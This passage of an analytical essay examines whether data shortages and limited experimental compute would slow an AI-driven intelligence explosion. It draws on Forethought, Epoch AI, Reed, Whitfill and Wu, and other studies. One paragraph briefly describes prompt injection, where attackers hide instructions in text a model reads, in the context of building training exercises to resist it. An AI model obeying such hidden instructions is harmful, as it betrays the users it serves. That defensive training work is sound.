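Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. On average, a yes/no observation can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty can pick out one hypothesis from 2^20 (1,048,576) equally likely ones. A few megabytes of video contain tens of millions of bits, and the basic equations of physics fit on a page, so by a simple count the video seems to hold plenty of data to infer them.

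This count assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely for each answer, given everything the observer already knows. A predictable answer carries less information. If p is the probability of "yes", an observation yields on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Average information per observation | Observations needed to find one hypothesis in a million |
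|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 20 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | about 43 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | about 250 |
| 100% | 0 bits | no number is enough |

Most of the bits in a video belong near the bottom of this table. titotal questions how much a twenty-first frame would add after twenty frames of an apple falling at a constant acceleration. A good experiment produces data that belongs in the top row, because the scientist arranges a situation in which rival theories predict different results.

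Knowing the law may not be enough to predict what happens. Consider a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. An ideal reasoner could guess this rule after seeing a few steps, but each step doubles any error in its estimate of the number. If the reasoner knows only the first 20 binary digits of the starting number, after 20 steps it knows nothing about where the number is between 0 and 1. Forecasting each further step requires one more binary digit of the starting number, however intelligent the reasoner is.

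Limited data also restricts how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather and other chaotic systems, because small measurement errors keep doubling. Twenty bits can single out one hypothesis in a million, or they can extend a forecast by the time it takes the error to double twenty times. A weather forecaster would need those extra bits for every part of the atmosphere that affects the result, so a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree would have to become accurate to a ten-millionth.

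When an AI system can't forecast events accurately, it can sometimes adjust to them as they happen instead. A pilot, for example, can't predict next week's gusts but can correct for each one as it comes. Adjusting takes much less foresight than forecasting, but it requires constant new observations.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he responded to a scenario in which a new AI works out protein folding in a few hours, orders some proteins online and has them assemble into a tiny machine a couple of days later. Kelly objected that science needs experiments, and many experiments take calendar time. Nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell, and physicists can't learn what a new particle collider would show by thinking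 about it. Scientists can run simulations faster, but they have to test those against the real thing. Kelly did expect AI to make science faster, but he didn't expect instant results.

Protein folding is a mixed example. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could, without a new experiment for each one. But it could do this because it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about five decades.

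Better reasoning can also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a biologist needs the answers to twenty yes/no questions, and each takes a month to answer in a cell culture. Running the experiments one after another takes twenty months. If the biologist can list all the hypotheses in advance and number them in binary, each experiment can test one digit, and all twenty can run in the same month. Choosing better experiments also helps, since the table above shows a gap of 20 to 250 between good questions and predictable ones.

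Reasoning can't remove the wait when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when a single experiment takes a long time. Researchers testing whether a drug gives people ten more years of life have to wait about that long, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the outcome. Finding such a sign usually takes long studies too. Kelly's objection is therefore strong against a takeoff that cures ageing in a week, but much weaker against one confined to fields where experiments are quick. He doesn't estimate how much AI could speed up slow experiments.

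### AlphaZero and unlimited practice

Board games provide the clearest case of an AI system learning without human data. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games. AlphaZero played against itself, and training adjusted its neural network to favour the moves its search favoured and to predict the winner more accurately. Within hours, it played chess better than one of the strongest existing programs.

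AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself, so its success doesn't prove that a good learner needs little data. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. The rules of chess determine the result of every game, so AlphaZero could generate as much correct feedback as its computing time allowed.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses AlphaZero to make a different point, that a learning method can transfer between fields even when a trained network doesn't. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning method can master both games. Forethought compares this to how people learn, which evolved for life on the savanna and also works for string theory. If AI researchers, human or artificial, find a method that learns from few examples in one field, it may well work in others.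 This is close to Yudkowsky's view of design. But the method still has to learn each field from that field's own data, and outside games the rules are seldom known in full.

### How much data language models need

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill, and language models are much less sample-efficient than children. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, a fairly generous estimate, has heard about 100 million words by the age of fourteen. Talkie, a model described in Sloan (2026), *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 2,000 times as many words. Talkie is small by current standards, and leading models train on trillions of tokens.

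Comparing children with language models is unfair in both directions. Children also see and touch things, and they inherit a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Language models learn far more facts than any child. A fairer test is how well each learns something new, and Talkie is useful here because its developers trained it only on text from before 1930. Sloan reports that Talkie can't really learn to program in Python, though a bright person from the 1930s could. A larger model might do better, so this is only modest evidence about the method.

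Whether the gap is closing depends on the kind of learning. For training from scratch, Forethought wrote in September 2026 that it was unclear how much sample efficiency had improved, and that AI still needed much more data than a person to learn a new skill. In-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its context without changing its weights, is already much more sample-efficient. But it relies on what the model learned in training, so it doesn't show that AI could have reached the same point with less data.

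It is also hard to tell whether a model is working something out or remembering it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this on a language model with 20 billion parameters. The model had to identify which of two rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, was the reinterpretation. It was right 87% of the time with the names visible and 48% with them disguised, where guessing would give 50%. It still got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the formula. The test had only five episodes and the model was far from the strongest available in 2026, but the drop suggests that its success with famous cases came mostly from memory.

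In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a harder check. They would give an AI system everything people knew before a scientific breakthrough, but nothing learned later, and see whether it could make the discovery itself.

Testing AI in invented worlds is a simpler way to avoid the problem of memory. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built an AI scientist called Albert and had it experiment in five virtual worlds, including ones for chemistry, genetics and physics, to discover hidden laws unlike those on Earth. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that success rose sharply with the newest models over about six months, though unevenly across models and worlds. This is better evidence that AI can infer new rules than any retelling of Einstein's discovery. But Albert's experiments were simulated, so they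 avoided the delays of physical experiments, such as waiting for cells to grow.

### Where reasoning can replace observation

A system can get further by thinking if it already has a way to check its answers. In chess or formal mathematics it can check them against the rules, and in programming it can run the code. In other fields, the check has to come from outside the system.

| Field | What checks the answer | What better reasoning can save |
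|---|---|---|
| Board games, formal proofs | Known rules | Nearly all outside observation |
| Software with a clear specification | Running the program | Most of it, except finding out what users want |
| Protein structure | Past laboratory measurements | Many new experiments, where similar proteins are known |
| Cell biology, medicine | Living cells and patients | Badly chosen experiments, but not the time each result takes |
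| Long-range weather | New measurements | Very little once the errors have grown |
| Private facts, such as a password or a company's plans | Access to the fact itself | Some guesses, when the fact follows a pattern |

A system could therefore become far better than people at mathematics and programming while its knowledge of medicine grew much more slowly. Hanson's model of slow accumulation fits the lower rows better, and Yudkowsky's model of rapid gains from better design fits the upper ones. AI research falls somewhere between the two. Many of its experiments give quick results, but researchers have no set of rules for working out which training method will work best, so they have to try them.

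## Whether a shortage of training data would slow takeoff

AI research has no set rules, so AI systems have to learn it from data, and a shortage of data could slow a takeoff. Forethought's September 2026 paper on data bottlenecks examines where shortages might occur and concludes that they would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

### Three shortages and three phases

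A developer can run short of data in three ways. It lacks quantity if it needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles. It lacks quality if it needs better examples of the same skills, such as expert solutions to hard maths problems. It lacks coverage if it has no examples of a skill. For instance, a developer might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one.

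Forethought also divides AI progress into three phases. In the first, developers scale up their systems until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI improves very quickly at AI research. In the third, AI spreads through the economy and learns thousands of particular jobs.

On this account, the explosion starts when a company's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought guesses that people and AI together might then do ten times as much research work as people alone. If labour accounts for half of research progress and computing power for the other half, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten).

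| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger training runs | Already reduces the gains from larger training runs | Could cause a long delay if skills carry over poorly from one task to another |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a significant problem | Harder to raise above the level of the best humans | New techniques have no human writing to learn from |
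| Spread through the economy | Little needed if AI learns as efficiently as people | Messy data would do, as it does for people | The main gap, but one that would close quickly in competitive industries |

Forethought expects no shortage of data during the explosion because better software can reach the same ability with less computing power and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. But some new algorithms only help in larger training runs, which use more data and more chips. On a fixed stock of chips, this could halve the return to research, r, for example from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. Forethought reasonably counts this as a limit on computing power, but progress could still stall even without a data shortage.

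### Data better than the best humans can produce

So far, developers have improved their training data mostly by bringing it closer to the best human work. They filter out bad text and pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Other companies turn complex human-written software into exercises in which an AI has to reproduce it.

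These methods stop working once AI is better than the experts. A system then has to create better examples than any it has seen. For instance, it might think about a problem for a long time and train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. This takes computing power that could have gone into other research, so Forethought expects progress to slow once training data is as good as human experts can make it.

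It says progress probably won't stop there, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. An expert can already write a task that no person could do, along with a test for whether a system has done it. A system that learns to pass the test produces examples better than any human's. As with reasoning in general, this works best where answers are easy to check, so it should help more with proofs than with research plans.

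The size of the slowdown is hard to judge. Data in many fields has been approaching the human ceiling for some time, and if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Forethought also describes a version in which progress speeds up once data passes the ceiling. This could happen if data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, which would mean recent progress has already been slowed every year, and if making data from scratch gets no harder as ability rises. Forethought leans towards a single slowdown at the ceiling instead.

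### The paradigm tax

Language models learned about the transformer mostly from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs, rather than from the paper that introduced it. No such material exists for a technique that an AI system invented last week. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability the "paradigm tax".

When AI first matches human researchers overall, it will probably be faster, more numerous and better read than they are, but will still need far more data to learn anything new. It will then invent new training methods, programming languages and ways of organising research. As these replace the old ones, the human writing it learned from will become less useful. The AI may then be worse than a person at working with its own inventions, and could fall below human level at AI research as a whole.

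An AI could make up for the shortage by writing up each discovery and training its successor on the result, but a few papers wouldn't be enough for a system that needed millions of documents to learn how the transformer works. The AI would have to generate a whole literature on each discovery, with explanations, worked examples and code for many settings. This is possible, but it is a lot of work that today's researchers don't have to do. A company could limit the work by adopting only the inventions that are clearly worth it, though it would then pass up some promising ones.

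The tax shrinks as AI gets better at learning from few examples. Eventually AI might pick up new techniques faster than people do, since thousands of copies could practise at once, but Forethought expects this only late in the explosion. A reader objected in a comment on the paper that an explosion might not start until AI learns about as efficiently as people, because researchers need good judgement about which experiments to run and must keep updating it as the field changes.

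This is a serious objection, because Forethought relies on the explosion to produce the efficient learner. The paper's partial answer is that people would keep doing the parts of the work for which there is little data. Without them, AI would have to compensate with constant checking and very long thinking. This answer is reasonable for the early months, but as long as people do part of the work, their speed limits the loop.

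### Whether the delays leave acceleration intact

Forethought argues that both delays make every step harder by roughly the same amount, so if each step would have been shorter than the last, it still will be. We can test this with three equal gains in ability that would take 12, 6 and 3 months if data were plentiful.

| Effect of the shortage | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
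| None | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Every step takes 6 months longer | 18 | 12 | 9 | 39 |
| Steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

With a constant penalty of 50%, each step still takes half as long as the one before, as the paper claims. If the shortage instead adds a fixed six months, perhaps because developers must record experts at work for each step, the steps keep getting shorter but never take less than six months. In the last row, the penalty doubles with each step, and there is no acceleration.

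The penalty has to double every time in this example only because the steps shrink so fast. With the growth exponent of 1.1 used earlier, where each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, a penalty that grew by 7% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. If r were 1.9, near the top of the estimates that Chan and colleagues report, and research work ran in parallel equally well, the penalty would have to grow by about 22% per doubling. In the equation dA/dt = k × A^p, a constant penalty lowers k, while a growing one lowers p.

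The paper predicts a constant penalty because no step above the human ceiling can draw on human data. That lack of data would make every step harder, but not necessarily by the same proportion. Checking results might take more effort as the work moves further from anything people understand, but better AI should also be better at making its own data.

The paradigm tax probably grows at first, because the first techniques AI invents will resemble those people have written about but later ones may not. The tax should level off once little human writing is still useful. The risk of stalling is therefore greatest early in the explosion, when a loop only just above the threshold could get stuck until people and new chips moved it forward. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

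### Reed's objection

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, expects longer delays. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the AI news site Transformer, he argues that AI research consists of many skills, each of which takes real-world experience to learn. They include writing clean code, designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computing clusters and making the chips. He says much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run, so even a very efficient learner would have nothing to learn it from.

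Reed imagines that every employee of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, wears a camera, talks through their work and answers the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin training. The first attempt would fail, and they would need more time to work out how to use this kind of data. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Reed also thinks an automated researcher would be worst at inventing new paradigms.

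The best reply is that AI companies do AI research every day. A company that wants to automate surgery needs access to a hospital, but one that wants to automate AI research can observe its own staff. It can see where its systems fail, ask its experts for demonstrations, and build tests and exercises for whatever is missing. It can also buy data or generate it. Davidson, now at Forethought, told the site Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and that some people guess the companies use about 20% of their computing power to generate more.

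Money doesn't always buy expertise quickly, though. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training exercises for several leading AI companies. Some of the exercises teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. To write these, his company needs outstanding security testers, who are in limited supply. If developers try to go too fast, he says, they will "just produce slop".

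The TSMC example is strong evidence against a takeoff that depends on new chips, but a software intelligence explosion can happen without them. Within software, Reed's best example is research judgement. If a company has 500 senior researchers and each makes two important decisions a month, it can record 12,000 decisions a year. That is a tiny dataset by current standards, and it may take months to learn whether each decision was good.

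Forethought accepts much of this for the first phase, and says that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. But a delay before AI matches human researchers postpones takeoff without slowing it. If companies keep buying chips in the meantime, takeoff could even be faster.

### How much human text is left

The best-known estimate of the supply of text comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, they expected developers to be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments, similarly judged that there was probably enough data to keep scaling until 2030, with great uncertainty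 after that.

Earlier forecasts of this kind were too pessimistic. In 2022 the Epoch researchers predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They moved the date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of performance. Even when the text runs out, developers can keep training larger models on it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would bring gains as large as those from up to 100 times more computing power before progress levelled off.

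Better training methods can get a little more out of the same text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next word both in ordinary text and in copies with random words hidden. Hiding words makes it harder for a model to memorise a passage instead of learning general patterns. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, though it took more computing power.

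Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text harms a large model more than a small one. This penalty does grow as systems improve, but it applies to progress made by building larger models, and a software intelligence explosion doesn't require models to grow.

The shortage has not stopped progress so far. Forethought thinks a lack of good internet text held AI back in 2025, but that new techniques, such as reinforcement learning, kept up the overall pace.

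### Training on text that models write

If models could write their own training data, the supply of human text would matter much less. Some researchers worry that training on such data would cause model collapse, in which models get worse because errors build up and variety disappears.

The results of training on model-written text depend on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 1,000 language models trained on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no better than ordinary text. Textbook-style material, which a model wrote from keywords or outlines, was clearly worse on its own, and some mixtures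 containing it showed signs of collapse, though a mixture with one-third textbook material eventually beat ordinary web text.

A student model can also do better than the model that wrote part of its training data. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a student on text of which 32% came from a rewriter, a model that restates documents in other forms. Training the student took about a tenth of the computing power used to train the rewriter, yet the student was better at predicting text from 10 of 16 sources. A matching model trained only on human text already beat the rewriter on 6 of the 16, which makes this result less impressive. On average across all the sources, the student was slightly worse than the rewriter.

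Another experiment by Roberts and colleagues is closer to the situation in a takeoff. They trained a rewriter on a fixed store of 5 billion tokens, then had it turn the same documents into tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists, and explanations of mathematics. They then trained a new model of the same size on the originals and the rewrites together. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, the new model did better than any model that only reread the originals. The rewriter had also learned from 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, so the process had some outside help. Still, the result supports the reply to Benthall that a system can improve a good deal by making better use of data it already has.

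These results mainly concern the quantity of training data. Both teams scored their models largely on how well they predicted human text, so the experiments don't show whether AI can make data better than the best human work. They also provide little evidence about the paradigm tax, since rewriting starts from an existing document. The closest test is the textbook material, which did worst, but the model that wrote it dated from 2023 and had only 7 billion parameters. A much stronger model might do better, but Kang's team found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training text.

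### Whether trained skills carry over to other tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the resulting skills carry over to other tasks, a developer can train a model on a few of the skills in Reed's list, and the model will gain many of the others without being trained on them. Otherwise, the developer has to build training data for nearly all of them.

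*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. Training on maths helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points in both.

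Other experiments are more hopeful, at least for tasks with checkable answers. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model that practised algorithmic puzzles improved by 29% in algebra and 22% in geometry without training on either. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training in one field improved performance in another in nine of twelve pairings. Training on maths carried over best, while training on database queries made a model worse at maths.

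Skills seem to transfer less easily from checkable tasks to open-ended ones than the other way round. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved performance in maths and programming nearly as much as training directly on those subjects. But training with automatic right-or-wrong checks soon stopped helping on open-ended tasks. AI research involves both kinds of task.

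Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant result for long projects in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained a model on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and other tools, but no software engineering. Its score still rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on a test of command-line work. On the software problems, it also ran a formal test of its work 73% of the time, up from 38%.

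Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and did only one training run. Before reinforcement learning began, the model also imitated a stronger model's successful attempts, so either stage could have caused the gain. But it makes sense that habits such as checking one's work would carry over more easily than knowledge of medicine or law. If so, an automated researcher might learn careful working methods from almost any long task but still need specific data on which research ideas turn out well.

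### Learning the rest of the economy's work

An AI system that had become superhuman at AI research would still know little about most jobs. Forethought expects that by then it would learn at least as efficiently as a person. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would yield more than 300 years of experience. A role that only one person fills would take longer, because the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

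If 1,000 people record their work for four months, they produce more than 300 years of recordings, but they don't see everything that one person sees in a long career. If they all record from March to June, none of them records closing the books in December. Recordings of loan officers' decisions won't show which borrowers default two years later. Old company records could fill many of these gaps, so whether a data shortage slows takeoff depends a lot on whether companies share them.

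Many companies don't want AI developers to train on their private data. This data may give a company an advantage over its rivals, and an AI that learned from it could end up working for those rivals. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. Villalobos and colleagues also doubted that developers would use private data such as instant messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because the data is split among competing companies.

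Forethought replies that an AI company could pay the data's owner more than the owner would ever earn from the data, perhaps in company shares, because the resulting AI would be useful across the economy. Alternatively, the company could train a separate system that only the owner may use. This would protect the owner's advantage, but each system would learn from less data.

Companies might refuse even a generous offer for their data. Forethought gives the example of three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm now controls the one scarce ingredient and takes $4, leaving the other two with $1 between them, less than the $2 they started with. Each firm does best by holding out while the others sell. Forethought isn't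 sure how realistic this is. Managers may also want to keep running their companies, employees may resist training their replacements, and firms may not trust the AI company to honor an exclusive deal.

Legal barriers may be weaker than they look, since companies already store sensitive data with cloud providers under standard contracts. Safety could cause a longer delay. Transformer cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that self-driving cars have taken decades because developers can't let a car learn from millions of crashes as AlphaZero learned from millions of lost games. Supporters of a fast takeoff reply that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. That shows it is possible to learn from so little practice, though the teenager has already spent years learning how people and objects move.

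Forethought guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion, because once one firm adopts it, competition will soon force the others to follow. A tax office or a public hospital doesn't face that pressure, so it could withhold its data for much longer.

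## Whether AI research can go faster without more experiments

AI companies can watch their researchers at work, but they can't record what those researchers haven't discovered yet. Discovering it takes experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, so access to this kind of information depends on chips.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips, and a useful test takes 100 of them for a week, so it can run ten tests a week. If automation gives it 1,000 researchers instead of ten, it will have far more ideas but still only ten tests a week. The extra researchers can help by picking the ten best ideas to test, or by finding a way to test an idea on ten chips. Whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much more researchers can learn from the same chips in these ways.

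### How well labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements. At 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

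The usual formula for research effort, F, combines experimental compute, E, and labour, L:

F = (½ × E^s + ½ × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The factors of ½ give the two inputs equal weight. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = √(E × L). In the table, both inputs start at 1 and only labour increases.

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
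| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

With a hundred times the labour, research effort rises to about 2 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 times at 1 and 30 times at 2. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but at 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the starting level, which would leave room for a great deal of progress before compute ran short.

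We can find the effect on the growth exponent, p, by replacing labour with F in Jones's equation and keeping λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. If σ is above 1, p eventually reaches 1.1, the same value as when experiments were left out of the model. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, p is 0.8. If σ is below 1, p ends up at 0.5, the value for a fixed human workforce. With these numbers, acceleration on fixed chips sustains itself only if σ is above 1.

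### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu fitted a line relating the logarithm of research compute per employee to the logarithm of the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and took its slope as their estimate of σ.

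Two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute differ widely. The first measures research compute in raw calculations and gives 2.58. The second measures it by the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. Extra researchers are therefore very good substitutes for compute by the first estimate, but nearly useless without more compute by the second.

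A simplified example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and companies use 100 times as much research compute per employee. A tenfold change in relative price has led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to employees, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the largest training runs have also grown a hundredfold. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much, but companies can still run the same number per employee. Measured in experiments, the tenfold change in price has not affected the ratio, so the elasticity is 0.

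Neither estimate is strong, since both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this comes close to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. It is also less stable, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices, though 0.89 is within the margin of error of 1. The second estimate stays well below 1 in every version.

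### How companies divide their research compute

Newer figures cast doubt on the one-third ratio. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of that spending went to final training runs for each company's released models. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

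| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. All three shares are rough. MiniMax's drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final runs, while Whitfill and Wu put research at a third of training. The two figures may be based on different divisions between research and training. A wrong ratio wouldn't change the estimated elasticities if it stayed constant, but nobody has published figures that show whether it did.

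Epoch AI concludes that companies trailing the leaders still have to pay for experiments, even though they can learn from the leaders' work. Z.ai, for example, spends about the same share on final runs as OpenAI. MiniMax also trails the leaders but spends a larger share on final runs, and it may have needed fewer experiments because it copied what works. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models.

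Spending also hints at how much each input contributes. If companies spend money where it helps most, then at an elasticity of 1 each input's weight in the formula equals its share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort only 4.6 times, instead of 10. With compute fixed, a return to research, r, of 1.2 would fall to 0.4.

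AI systems that do research use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share may have started from almost nothing, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how large it is at any laboratory. But total compute budgets are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A takeoff that lasted a year or more would therefore allow more experiments than a model with a fixed number of chips does, unless larger training runs used up the added compute.

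### What would settle the question

Spending data is limited evidence, because a company's spending depends on what investors will fund as well as on what its researchers need. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI systems as the extra labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

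However, asking how much doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. No manager can guess progress that precisely, and even a real experiment would need many teams to detect the difference. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises to 2, 10 and 30 times its original level. A company can't hire 100 times as many people for a test, but it can run 100 copies of an AI system. AI labour would therefore make the experiment more informative and cheaper, provided the AI systems can do most of what the researchers do.

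The experiment could decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions only if it also varied the size of the model that each team is trying to improve. Some teams might work on a small model and others on one 100 times larger, with the same labour and compute. If all the teams make similar progress, raw compute is the right measure. If the teams with the larger model fall far behind, researchers need experiments close to full size, and the lower estimate of σ is more accurate.

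### Gains that appear only at large scale

In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson argues that the debate over a software intelligence explosion depends partly on the closely related question of whether the most important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If researchers can recognise a breakthrough only in a very large training run, a fixed stock of chips limits how many breakthroughs they can find.

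The history of language models provides some evidence on this. An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They swapped the newer components of a small modern transformer for older ones and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the changes made a difference of less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, made a difference of a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, the total came to less than 100.

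Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computing power as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, switching to transformers would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text, which also matters more at large scale, would reduce it by a further factor of 3.7. The researchers could reconstruct a total gain of a factor of 3,360, and these two changes account for 88% of it when gains are counted in doublings.

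On this account, much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from running a few good algorithms on ever larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that share one efficient design but grow larger every year. These transformers' efficiency improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated to budgets many thousands of times larger than those tested, and better-tuned LSTMs might have shrunk the gap. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out later reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning. Its finding that the gap grows with scale is more reliable than any particular estimate of the gap's size.

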